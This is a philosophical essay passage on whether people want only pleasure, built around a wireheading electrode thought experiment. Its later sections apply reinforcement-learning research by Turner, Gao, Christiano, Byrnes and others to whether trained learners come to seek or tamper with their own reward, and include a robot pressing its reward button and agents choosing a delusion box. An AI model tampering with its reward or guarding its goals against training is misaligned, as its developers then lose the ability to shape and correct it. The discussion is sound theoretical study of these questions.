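Other selfish motives remain. A woman can still feel guilty after she leaves the room, so if high empathy makes her expect more guilt, she has a selfish reason to stay. According to Brunero, Sober and Wilson conclude that such experiments refute simple forms of egoism (the view that all ultimate goals are self-interested) but cannot settle whether egoism is true. Defenders of egoism can always propose another internal reward, such as a warm feeling or avoiding a painful memory. Sober and Wilson compare people who help for these rewards to a heroin addict who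 can get his drug only by helping people, and whom nobody would call an altruist.

Brunero gives a good reason to think the comparison fails. The addict helps because he believes that helping will get him heroin. Brunero contrasts him with Barry, who wants his father to be healthy and gets a warm feeling from having this desire. Barry need not have any belief about the feeling, and he doesn't treat his father's health as a way of getting it. An internal reward therefore counts against altruism only if the person helps in order to get it. Finding that helpers feel good afterwards does not show that they helped for the sake of the feeling.

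Stich, Doris and Roedder are more hopeful about laboratory experiments. Their chapter *Altruism* reviews Batson's work along with the evolutionary arguments. They think the experiments have made real progress but have not resolved the dispute, and they find neither side's evolutionary case convincing. Their cautious verdict fits the evidence. Each experiment can rule out one selfish explanation, and the rest become less plausible as defenders have to invent them one at a time.

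In *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025), Doris, Stich and two colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the many meanings that philosophers and scientists give the word "altruism". The only meaning that matters for claim A is an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare. But claim A could be false even if nobody has such a desire. Batson himself, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), suggests that people may also care about a group as a whole, or about principles such as justice. If even one person wants justice for its own sake, claim A is false.

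The experiments are only indirect evidence about the electrode. The women chose between a limited number of shocks and an uncomfortable memory. Their choices suggest that concern for a stranger can outweigh some pain, but not that it could outweigh a lifetime of pleasure.

### Desires that pleasure has trained

Silverstein gives the fullest hedonist account of why people refuse. He defends the claim that only happiness makes a life go well for the person who lives it. He does not defend claim A, and grants that "we care about more than our experiences". He aims to show that people can want to stay out of the machine even though connecting would be better for them.

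Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes overwhelmingly addictive, to show that wanting something does not prove it is good for you. Nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, nobody enjoys it, and people turn down a cure. It would be odd to conclude that smoking is the only thing that makes their lives go well. The case resembles "wanting" without "liking", and it weakens the inference from what people want to what is good for them.

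He also suggests that people may refuse because a life in the machine seems ugly or unworthy of a human being, not because it would be bad for them. This may help hedonism about well-being, but it doesn't help claim A, because someone who gives up bliss to live a worthy life wants something besides pleasure.

Silverstein then explains where the desire for reality comes from, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When something repeatedly brings happiness, people come to want it, eventually for its own sake. He gives the example of a student who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it and later continues even when she does not. But enough unpleasant experiences would eventually wear away her desire to continue.

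He adds the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at pleasure usually get less of it. People therefore tend to learn from pleasure itself not to pursue it directly. Deception usually ends in suffering, so they also learn to value contact with reality. On this account, people refuse the machine because they bring these desires, which suit the ordinary world, to a thought experiment in which deception is painless and the direct pursuit of happiness works perfectly.

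This is a plausible account of how people come to refuse, and it applies the learned-desire version. Brandt's claim that all desires arise this way is harder to believe, and Silverstein says his own argument requires only that a large share of them do. One objection, from the handout, is that a person can want her first cake before cake has ever given her pleasure. Past pleasure could not explain that desire, though it could be innate. The salt-starved rats that ran to a lever they had always found unpleasant raise the same difficulty, at least for "wanting".

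Silverstein also argues that because all desires grew out of happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for people in itself. His account of how desires arise does not support this conclusion. By the same reasoning, the role of natural selection in shaping those desires would show that spreading one's genes is what makes a life go well, which is absurd.

Garson turns the learned-desire idea into a theory of motivation, which he calls reinforcement hedonism. He contrasts it with inferential hedonism, the view that people want things other than pleasure only because they infer that those things will bring pleasure. Under reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including other people's welfare, but such a desire survives only while it remains associated with pleasure. The pleasure may come from imagining that the desire is satisfied. A monk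 can keep wanting sex all his life because he enjoys the thought of it, and a person can keep hoping for world peace that never comes.

For evidence, Garson cites the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks that pleasure and pain connect two systems in the brain. One represents goals and how to reach them. The other consists of reflexes and associations tied to the body's needs. In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it feel sick a few hours later. The rat still sought the sugar water afterwards, because its goal had not changed. It stopped wanting the sugar water only when it tasted it again and immediately felt sick.

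Garson admits that an inferential hedonist could explain this result too, since the rat might have learned that sugar water would no longer be pleasant. He prefers his own theory because he thinks Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument counts against inferential hedonism. He is also more cautious than Muehlhauser about what the research on "wanting" and "liking" has shown. Kent Berridge told Garson that he knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing it would bring no pleasure. The cocaine users who pressed for doses they could not feel are not such a case, because they had no strong conscious desire for what they took to be salt water.

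Reinforcement hedonism is weakest in its claim that only pleasure strengthens our ultimate desires. Garson concedes that his theory would be in doubt if pleasure and the strengthening of desires were two separate effects of the same cause, such as dopamine. The experiments in which dopamine taught rats new associations without making the cues attractive do not settle this, because learning what follows a cue is not the same as acquiring an ultimate desire. Long-lasting attachments are a better test. A mother with severe depression may get no pleasure from her children, or even from thinking about them, and still look after them for years. Garson could reply that neglecting them would hurt more, since his theory also counts the avoidance of pain. That reply would need evidence that the pain sustains her desire and does not merely result from it.

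If Marta believes the offer and refuses it, the expected-pleasure version is false, because she has turned down what she expects to be the greater pleasure. The pleasant-thought and learned-desire versions are consistent with her refusal, but they cannot be used to defend claim A, because neither implies that pleasure is all she wants.

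## How can a learner trained by reward decline to seek reward?

If Marta learned from past rewards to want her daughter to thrive, her refusal of the electrode is not surprising. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and a learner with that aim would presumably accept the electrode. There is no conflict if the definition describes the training process rather than the aims of the resulting learner. A simple learning rule shows how a learner's aims can differ from what its training maximizes.

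### A rule that acts after the choice

Policy-gradient methods adjust a learner's policy directly. The learner has a preference for each action, expressed as a number, and picks actions at random, with higher preferences giving higher probabilities. After each action, its preferences change by:

change = α × reward × gradient of log P(action)

P(action) is the probability the learner assigned to the action when it chose. The gradient is the direction in which to move the preferences to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves them in that direction, and a larger reward moves them further. As before, α is the learning rate.

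Reward enters the formula only after the learner has acted, and only for the action it took. The learner does not need to predict reward, or even be able to represent it.

Suppose a learner can either work, for a reward of 1, or press a switch that stimulates its reward signal directly, for a reward of 10. Let α = 0.5, and suppose that earlier training has put "work" ahead of "wire" by 8 units. The usual way of turning preferences into probabilities, called softmax, gives:

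P(wire) = 1 / (1 + e⁸) ≈ 1 / 2,982

With two actions, the rule raises the preference for the chosen action by α × reward × (1 − P(chosen action)) and lowers the other preference by the same amount. Since α is 0.5, the two changes together shift the gap between the preferences by reward × (1 − P(chosen action)) in favour of the chosen action.

Each time the learner works, "work" therefore gains only about 1 × 1/2,982, or 0.0003. These gains add up, and after about 3,000 decisions the chance of "wire" has halved. The probability that the learner has never pressed the switch after n decisions is roughly 3,000 / (3,000 + n). This is one half when n is 3,000, so the median wait for the first press is about 3,000 decisions.

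When the learner does press the switch, the gap shifts by almost the full 10 units:

| Moment | Lead of "work" over "wire" | Chance of "wire" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| After about 3,000 rewarded decisions to work | 8.7 | 1 in 6,000 |
| After one try of "wire" | −1.3 | 0.79 |
| After a second try in a row | −3.4 | 0.97 |

Under the same rule, the median learner making one decision a day would work for about eight years before first pressing the switch, and would then probably press it again the next day. The wait does not depend on the size of the untried reward.

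Many versions of the rule subtract the expected reward from the actual reward and use the difference, the prediction error δ, in place of reward. Work that brings the expected reward of 1 then leaves the learner's choices unchanged, so the chance of "wire" stays at 1 in 3,000 until the first try. The median wait for that try is shorter, at about 2,070 decisions, and one try raises the chance to 0.73.

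The example makes trying the wire too easy, because brain surgery takes several steps that a person is unlikely to take by accident. If someone had to call a surgeon, turn up and sign a form, and each step independently had a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening, the chance of all three would be 1 in 27 billion. Trying a drug at a party takes only one step. The example also exaggerates how easily a single try leads to addiction, since most people who try heroin never become addicted.

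### Which thoughts get the credit?

A person's choices come from thoughts and habits, so the effect of a reward depends on which of them it strengthens. Alex Turner builds his argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines going for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it. These might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out a wallet. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to see friends and eat pizza, but not to seek reward itself.

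If someone went to the shop thinking "eating pizza sure will activate my reward circuitry", eating the pizza would strengthen that thought too, and enough repetitions could turn them into someone who seeks reward for its own sake. Even then, Turner notes, some of the reinforcement would go to ordinary thoughts about the shop and the food.

He suspects that the word "reward" misleads people by suggesting something that any learner would want, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

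One could object that the robot might have had thoughts about reward from the start. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally have had thoughts about keeping the walls blue, and nobody expects those to take over. The comparison is weak for people, because pleasure accompanies buns, hugs and praise alike, while walls change from place to place. Turner concedes that a learner with many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, but strengthen thoughts about each task only in that task. For example, "turn left at the corner" helps Marta get buns, whereas "do what will feel good" could be strengthened by whatever she does throughout the day.

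The timing of credit may limit this effect. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that credit may go mainly to whatever was in mind slightly before an unexpected reward. The sight of the bun comes before the sugar, but the pleasure comes with the sugar or after it, so pleasure probably gets less of the credit, though it may still get some. Byrnes therefore expects people to have a weak drive to wirehead, meaning they want more reward if all else is equal, but not a strong one, which would make reward the only thing they care about.

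Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of Turner's essay that once a learner understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Training should then favour seeking reward, unless reward and the task coincide perfectly, which they hardly ever do. For example, a child whose parents praise her for a tidy room can get the same praise by pushing everything under the bed.

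But the praise strengthens whatever the child was thinking, and she was probably thinking about her parents' faces. Seeking approval is a different goal from tidiness, but her parents' approval is still something outside her head. In everyday life, reward often comes without a particular event that normally precedes it, but it seldom comes without any of those events. Drugs and electrodes produce reward without them, and most people encounter drugs or electrodes, if at all, only after they have come to care about other things.

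### Does a learner have to try everything?

Some mathematical results seem to guarantee that learners end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner considers value iteration, which keeps a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of the states it can lead to. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward. The estimate for the airport near the drug rises first, then the estimate for the flight, and eventually the estimate for the learner's own front door, at which point the learner leaves home to take the drug.

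Value iteration works because it updates every entry in the table. A learner that must discover rewards by experience gets a similar guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every state. In the real world this would soon kill it, because some actions are fatal. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to people or to any realistic learner.

The guarantee concerns what happens eventually, so it tells us little about someone who lives for eighty years. The two-action learner's chance of not having pressed the switch after n decisions is 3,000 / (3,000 + n). This falls towards zero, so given unlimited time the learner will almost certainly press it. But after 27,000 decisions, one learner in ten still has not. For those learners, the chance of choosing "wire" at the next decision is about 1 in 30,000, and a single try would raise it only to 0.42.

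Learners can also come to favour an action they have never taken if it resembles actions that were rewarded. In the same discussion, Oliver Sourbut agrees that a simple policy-gradient method cannot strengthen an untried action, except in this way. If sweets, massages and wine have all strengthened Marta's tendency to do what she expects to feel good, some of that tendency may carry over to the electrode. How much depends on whether her brain treats the electrode as another pleasure or as an operation that would take her away from home.

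### What evolution selected for

A more general argument, without the details of credit assignment, is that training selects changes that bring more reward, so it should produce a learner that aims at reward.

Turner compares training by reward to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. But people care about sex, children, food and status instead, which tended to go together with passing on genes in their ancestors' lives. If selection always produced creatures that aim at what they were selected for, people would care most about spreading their genes. They would be eager to donate sperm and eggs, and few would use contraception. So selecting a learner for reward doesn't necessarily make it aim at reward, although a particular learner still might.

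Turner uses an example to explain why the step fails. Suppose a learner gets reward only when it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The learner would behave the same way in training whichever of the three it was pursuing, so other factors must determine which one it pursues, such as which idea it had first or which is easiest to learn.

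Christiano doubts that the comparison shows much. He says that people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. He also thinks that much of human motivation, such as the fear of death, does not look learned from reward. If so, people's indifference to reward is weak evidence about what learning from reward produces.

The two cases also differ in that pleasure is familiar from the first day of life, whereas nobody could have wanted to spread their genes before they had some idea of what genes are. By then, evolution had already shaped human desires. The comparison therefore works better against claim B, which concerns a brain signal most people have never heard of, than against claim A.

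Natural selection may also have acted directly against wireheading. *How likely is wireheading* points out that drug addicts who care more about their next hit than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. If fermented fruit and coca leaves have had this effect for long enough, some of people's resistance to wireheading may be inherited. Their refusal would then be a poor guide to how a newly built learner would behave. The essay leaves open whether selection explains why wireheading is rare in animals.

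### Protecting present goals

So far, the learner avoids the wire because it has never tried it. Marta, however, has read about the electrode and can refuse it because she foresees what it would do to her, a reason the two-action learner could not have.

Suppose Turner's robot wants the rubbish put away, and understands that pressing the button would gradually make it care about the button and stop putting rubbish away. It therefore leaves the button alone. The same reasoning works for almost any goal, because a learner that stops caring about something will usually do less to bring it about. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. They have learned to care about things such as their dogs, which they would neglect if they used the electrode.

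This argument applies only to a learner that already has other goals and can foresee what wireheading would do to it. Turner accepts that a learner that presses the button by chance early in training might learn to keep pressing it, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the learner can predict what it does. He compares this to keeping cocaine away from a baby.

Turner imagines a learner that has always collected raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It learns that there is a blueberry worth 100 at the end of a maze. It foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell replies that this combination of abilities is bizarre, because a learner that can predict how the reward will change it can also predict the reward, and any sensible planner would go and get it.

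Turner answers that, centuries before anyone knew about reward circuits, people noticed that a vice tends to strengthen itself and avoided vices for this reason. He is right about the history, but this does not fully answer the objection, because people also avoided vices that would ruin their health or reputation. Cannell assumes that a large predicted reward attracts the planner. This is true of a planner that scores its options by reward, but one that scores them by the number of raspberries can predict the reward of 100 just as accurately without scoring that option any higher for it.

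### The trainer and the trained

The AI researcher Leo Gao agrees with Turner that training by reward does not usually produce learners that aim at reward. But he thinks that a strong enough learning algorithm would still find wireheading. The algorithm searches for policies that earn a high reward, and the policies that earn the most are those that tamper with the reward. A policy does not have to aim at reward for the algorithm to select it. Its goal might instead involve a particular number in a computer's memory or a particular switch. According to Gao, whether training produces a policy that wireheads depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easy it is for a policy to wirehead, and which policies the algorithm tends to find first.

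One commenter objected that even a strong algorithm gets feedback only on what the current policy does. If the policy is clever enough to avoid the wire, the algorithm has no wire-seeking behaviour to strengthen. Gao replied that an algorithm could also plan. The brain's reward circuitry, for example, could in principle steer a person gradually towards something she had not yet recognised as addictive. He offers no evidence that the human brain works this way, and his point is mainly about what other learning systems might do.

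Gao's argument also raises a problem for claim B. Someone who wants "the signal" must want a particular brain event, such as the firing of certain dopamine neurons. Suppose the surgeon could make those neurons fire for ever but would first cut every fibre that leaves them, so that their firing no longer caused learning or made anything attractive. A person whose ultimate goal was the firing itself should still accept. If she refuses because the firing would now be pointless, she wanted something the firing used to cause.

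Gao applies his distinction between the algorithm and the policy to people. The reward circuitry is the learning algorithm that trains the rest of the brain. People identify with the trained part, roughly the neocortex, so the wants they report are that part's goals. People know that an electrode would maximise reward, but the circuitry responds only to rewards that actually arrive. Once the current is on, the circuitry rewires the rest of the brain to want more. Until then, the trained part can prevent this by keeping rewards out of reach, as when a drinker keeps no whisky in the house. In Gao's view, people become addicted when the trained part fails to predict what a drug will do.

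This explains how the same person can sincerely refuse the electrode before the operation and beg for the current after it. No second self inside them wants the electrode all along. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives, and he compares them to two gears in one machine. The innate part has no plans and no understanding of the world, so it cannot want an electrode that has not yet been switched on. The learning part cannot pursue any thought that the innate part marks as bad.

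Byrnes also argues that innate drives lie behind both a person's noble desires and her base urges, rather than each belonging to a different part of her. A hunger striker may regard her wish for freedom as her own and her hunger as an intrusion, but on Byrnes's account that wish may draw on social instincts such as pride. It feels more like hers partly because people connect thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others. If he is right, saying "I am my neocortex" does not settle which desires are really a person's own. Frankfurt's distinction between the willing and the unwilling addict did not settle this either.

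This lends little support to Claim B. Even if its defender says that the reward circuitry represents the real person, that circuitry has no goals in the relevant sense. It evaluates sugar when sugar arrives, but it doesn't want sugar, just as a thermometer registers heat without wanting to be hot.

### Learners that do aim at reward

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen whatever worked without predicting the results of each option. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, thinks this does not cover people. In an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he says that people use model-based learning at least some of the time, particularly for important decisions, when they imagine what each option would bring and estimate the reward. He concludes that people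 do optimise for reward but "we just do it badly".

Herd attributes refusals of Nozick's machine to how people estimate future reward. They cannot add up all the reward in a lifetime, so they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how good each would be. Suppose Marta imagines three results of accepting the electrode: bliss (worth 40), the end of her backache (worth 10) and her daughter crying at the window (worth −80). The average is −10, so she refuses if an ordinary day at home is worth 5.

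This calculation of reward contains a mistake. Once the current was on, Marta would not see her daughter cry, so the crying would not reduce her reward. Without the crying, the average is 25 and she should accept. If she wants reward, she should be glad when someone points this out. Most parents would answer that the child would still be crying. Herd could reply that the image of the crying child still influences them after the correction, as an optical illusion persists after it is explained. But people who know about an illusion stop trusting their eyes, whereas parents who refuse the electrode do not regard their concern as an error.

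Herd also predicts that the more rational and capable people are, the more strictly they will pursue reward. One critic replied that many highly rational people give up their own pleasure for what they value most. The critic added that a careful hedonist has to sacrifice pleasure now for the sake of a distant future self. That takes an ability to care about more than present pleasure, and a person with that ability could use it for something else. Herd admits that he does not know how to test his view directly.

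The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raises a different objection, arguing that even a model-free method can produce a learner that pursues reward. Suppose a network chooses between a left and a right lever, and training always rewards the left. If the reward then moves to the right and training stops, the network will keep choosing left forever. Suppose a second network has a memory of its recent rewards and is trained while the reward keeps switching sides. It learns to change levers after several failures in a row, and it can still do so after training ends. The training method had no model of the levers and did no planning, but the network it produced tracks reward.

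Branwen also uses the comparison with evolution to argue that the simplicity of a training process does not show that its products will not pursue reward. Evolution cannot plan, but it produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. He adds that a method that plans for reward may train a set of simple habits that involve no such planning.

This shows that the policy-gradient rule does not settle the matter, but the second network does not show that people aim at reward. The network uses rewards as evidence about which lever yields them, and people do the same when they choose a restaurant. Its training never gave it a choice between a lever that yielded rewards and a device that only made its memory show them, so we cannot tell from its behaviour with the levers which it would seek.

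### Two kinds of planner

Branwen's simple test for planning is whether you can go straight to the new place when someone tells you that your cheese has moved, without first going to the old one. People pass this test easily. But a planner also has to score the futures it predicts, and there are at least two ways to do so. It can predict how much reward each option would bring and pick the option with the most, or it can predict what would happen and score those events by the goals it has now.

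The difference is familiar from artificial agents. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that agents built to maximise observed reward will choose a box that falsifies what they observe, and contrasts them with agents whose goals refer to a model of the world. For people, several choices would separate the two planners:

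| Choice | Scores predicted reward | Scores events by present goals |
|---|---|---|
| The electrode for life | Accepts | Refuses, if it would cost her things she cares about |
| A secret success for her daughter, or false news of one | Prefers the false news | Prefers the real success |
| A drug that would make counting pebbles her greatest joy | Takes it | Refuses, unless she already wants new joys |
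| The pleasure of pizza, or the pizza | Takes the pleasure | Depends on why she wanted the pizza |

In practice, pursuing learned goals is harder to separate from pursuing reward, because the goals may themselves be predictions of reward. But a planner that picks the future with the highest estimated value, V, need not be pursuing reward, even though V comes from experience of reward. Byrnes explains why by picturing the brain as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. Whenever a reward is larger or smaller than the agent's desires led it to expect, the demon changes the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon knows nothing about the world and uses crude rules of thumb. The system as a whole tends towards higher reward, but the agent inside it plans to get whatever the demon has made desirable.

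Suppose a child learns that eating sweets is rewarding, and years later learns that the reward consists of signals in her brain. Her idea of eating sweets already predicts the reward, so no prediction error is left to make the idea of the signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and compares it to blocking, an effect Kamin found in rats. On this account, a person can know that an electrode would produce an enormous reward and still not want it, because knowing about a reward is different from having received it, and the electrode's learned value, V, stays low until the person tries it.

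A planner that truly scored its options by reward would use that fact at once and book the operation, as people book a flight to a beach they have only read about. People can therefore want pleasures they have never had. But they know what such pleasures are like from other beaches, or from warm days at home, and this knowledge may already have acquired some value. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a pleasure that no ordinary life contains.

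Research on animals suggests that the brain does more than look up stored rewards. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield discuss theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states. The salt-starved rats fit this idea because they valued a predicted event according to what they needed at the time. But these states are internal, so an electrode that convincingly imitated a full stomach or a healthy level of salt might make the current state seem to match the desired one without any food. The theories explain hunger better than they explain a mother's concern for her child.

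People's attitudes to changes in their own desires are more revealing. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and would not mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner that cared only about reward would treat the two changes alike, and would welcome either if the new desire were easier to satisfy. Someone who judges events by present goals would treat them differently, because people eat ice cream mostly for enjoyment and a new favourite would serve just as well, whereas the children would lose a father's care.

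Most people seem to share Byrnes's attitude, which makes them look more like the second kind of planner, with pleasure as one goal among several. But they don't always plan that way. A smoker who lights up without thinking, for example, is hardly planning at all. Some people deliberately learn to like olives or opera because they expect to enjoy them, but either kind of planner could do that.

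## If goals are not the signal, how are they related to it?

A parent who refuses the electrode for her children's sake is choosing by goals she already has, but her brain's reward signal presumably helped give her those goals. In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (May 2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx explained why it is hard to say how. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward drives learning by supplying the number r that corrects the learner's value estimates, and it is also what the learner tries to get. In a computer program, one number can serve both purposes. In people, the signals that could drive learning are simple and innate, such as the brain's response to sugar, and few people seem to live for those. People seem to live for things like a child's happiness or a mathematical proof, which are too complicated to be innate signals.

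One response is to doubt that the textbook picture fits people at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises as a dogma the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a reward signal. But the philosopher Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, cites a range of philosophers and scientists, including Julia Haas, who take reinforcement learning seriously as a model of the human mind. Sripada's own theory, valuationism (2025), holds, in de Font-Reaulx's summary, that the mind carries simple estimates of expected value, which steer behaviour without using concepts. The theory describes V but leaves open what V estimates.

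### Only the reward event

The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Carolyn Morillo, who wrote "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990) and *Contingent Creatures* (1995). On her theory, the only thing people want for its own sake is the reward event, which happens inside the head. Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, groups her with philosophers who think that pleasure is a felt part of some experiences and attracts people by its nature. If she is right, the reward event is both the reinforcement signal and the ultimate goal. Marta's bun and her daughter's happiness matter to her only because they set off that event, and she would want anything else that set it off equally well.

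A defender of this theory could say that Marta refuses because her daughter has set off the reward event thousands of times and an electrode never has. But someone who wanted only the reward event, and believed the surgeon, would not need to try the electrode before accepting it.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie also locates reward inside the head. He argues that memory, fantasy and planning directly activate the brain's reward centres, and that people usually attach the resulting reward to some outside event, which need not be rewarding in itself. This makes it puzzling that people bother with the world instead of daydreaming. Perhaps they do so because daydreams become less rewarding with repetition, while events outside their control continue to surprise them. The philosopher's electrode, however, would never become less rewarding, so if reward is all Marta wants, the electrode would remove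 her only reason to care what happens to her daughter.

### A short list of innate rewards

De Font-Reaulx uses "nativism" for the view that reward is the brain's innate response to a few things, such as energy-rich food, sex and bodily harm. On this view, everything else gets its value by predicting these things, as a $20 bill does. He thinks much of neuroscience takes nativism for granted. It fits temporal-difference learning well, because the reward function r stays fixed while the learned value V changes.

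He objects that nativism makes science and love mere means to food and sex. He adds that if reward is the signal itself, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button to produce it, whereas people regard such compulsive behaviour as a disorder and can resist it when they reflect. A nativist could reply that people want the food, not the signal it causes. Marta would then refuse the electrode because it brings her no food. But she would be giving up a lifetime of bliss for her meals, and her daughter would not be a reason for refusing unless children are also on the list.

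The list clearly has to be longer. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) note that monkeys will work on puzzles for long periods with no outside reward, and that even useless information produces brain responses similar to those for food. They find it hard to see how evolution could have produced such a variety of rewards, which now includes sudoku. But nativists can explain sudoku if curiosity is innate.

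Sripada describes a more flexible arrangement, using the example of a Detroit Lions football fan. The fan is born with a liking for company and displays of athletic skill, and he enjoys both while watching games with his father and friends. Through a process Sripada calls attachment, the team itself becomes a source of reward signals. Marta might similarly have been born with a liking for a baby's warmth and smell, and become attached to one particular child. She would then refuse the electrode for her daughter's sake.

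This theory is better than the short list, but it is no longer clear that everything else is a means to the innate rewards. Many fans still follow their team after their father has died and their friends have moved away. If the attachment can outlast the pleasures that produced it, the fan has acquired a new ultimate goal, and the explanation depends mostly on how attachment works, of which Sripada offers only a first outline.

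### Desire as a state of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder's theory ties desire to the reward system, but the thing desired is still something like a daughter, not the reward signal. According to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the three faces in the title of his 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. Many philosophers define desire by its connection with action and hedonists define it by pleasure, while Schroeder defines it by reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) quotes a later version of the theory, written by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, in which wanting P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward".

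In the technical sense used here, something is a reward for a person if her brain's representation of it helps produce the signal that drives reinforcement learning. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile triggers a positive learning signal, Juan wanted the smile, or more likely the approval behind it. On this account, neither the push to act nor the pleasure is essential to desire, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *In Praise of Desire*.

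Pober compares a desire to a light bulb with a switch. A thought or perception of the desired thing flips the switch, and the light is the learning signal. The bulb stays connected when it is off, just as Marta still wants her daughter to thrive while Marta is asleep. The electrode would light the bulb without using the switch. It would give Marta the signal without bringing about anything she wants, so she has no reason to accept it.

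Schroeder's account of pleasure suggests the same conclusion. He thinks pleasure is a sense that more of what one wants is happening than one expected, and that the pleasure of a daydream is a misrepresentation. The pleasure of electrical brain stimulation would presumably be a misrepresentation too.

This explanation depends on what Marta's brain represents. A forged letter saying her daughter is happy would trigger the signal just as well as a real one. To show that Marta wants her daughter to be happy, and not just to seem happy, Schroeder needs a separate theory of what brain states represent. He takes his approach from the philosopher Fred Dretske, so his explanation of Marta's refusal depends on whether that approach is right.

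The reviewer of the 2004 book raises two further problems. First, Schroeder counts only stable desires as intrinsic, but the desire for food comes and goes with appetite. He therefore treats eating as a means of satisfying an unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and other bodily levels steady. The reviewer replies that a hungry child reaching for a bread roll surely wants more than that. Second, dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and some fire in response to pain. If any learning signal were enough for a desire, a rat would want every light that surprised it. Schroeder can avoid this by counting only signals that follow the mathematical rules for reward, but then he cannot simply identify the reward signal with dopamine.

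Pober thinks Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries one to please her host and loves it. Her reward system produces a positive learning signal, so on Schroeder's theory she must already have wanted something of the kind. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, he did not really want it. Schroeder can reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge acquired a new desire.

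Pober therefore identifies desires with what the reward system predicts will be rewarding, not with what it registers as rewarding on receipt. His main argument is that a desire has to move a person before she gets what she wants, and the response to receiving it comes too late to do that. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that a desire may well represent something.

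The disagreement affects how to describe the electrode case. Before the operation, Marta's reward system predicts no reward from the current, so on Pober's theory she does not want it. After a week of use, her reward system would predict a reward, and she would want the current. This fits the woman with the dial, who kept demanding her device back. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addiction inflates the brain's predictions but does not change intrinsic desires, so on their view her demands would not show what she wanted for its own sake. On Pober's theory the inflated prediction is itself a desire, although she may have stronger desires.

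### Reward from getting closer to a goal

So far, a person comes to want something because her brain finds it rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that for many human aims the order is reversed. A person adopts a goal, and getting closer to it generates the reward. They start from hunger and thirst, where the body has a desired level, or setpoint, and a drink is rewarding because it brings the body closer to that level. They propose that people form similar setpoints for such things as money, health and moral worth. In simplified form:

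reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance afterwards

Suppose Marta rates her daughter's progress at school at 6 and her own rest at 9, and wants both to be 10. The gaps are 4 and 1, so if distance is measured in a straight line, she is √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.12 from her goals. Helping with homework raises the first score to 7 and reduces the distance to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, for a reward of 0.96. An extra hour of sleep instead raises the second score to 10 and reduces the distance to 4, for a reward of 0.12. Both actions raise a score by one point, but the one that narrows the larger gap brings about eight times the reward.

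Marta has an obvious reason to refuse the electrode, because it would not help her daughter at school. The current might make her brain register progress that had not happened, as a broken fuel gauge can show a full tank, but someone who wants to drive home would not break the gauge on purpose.

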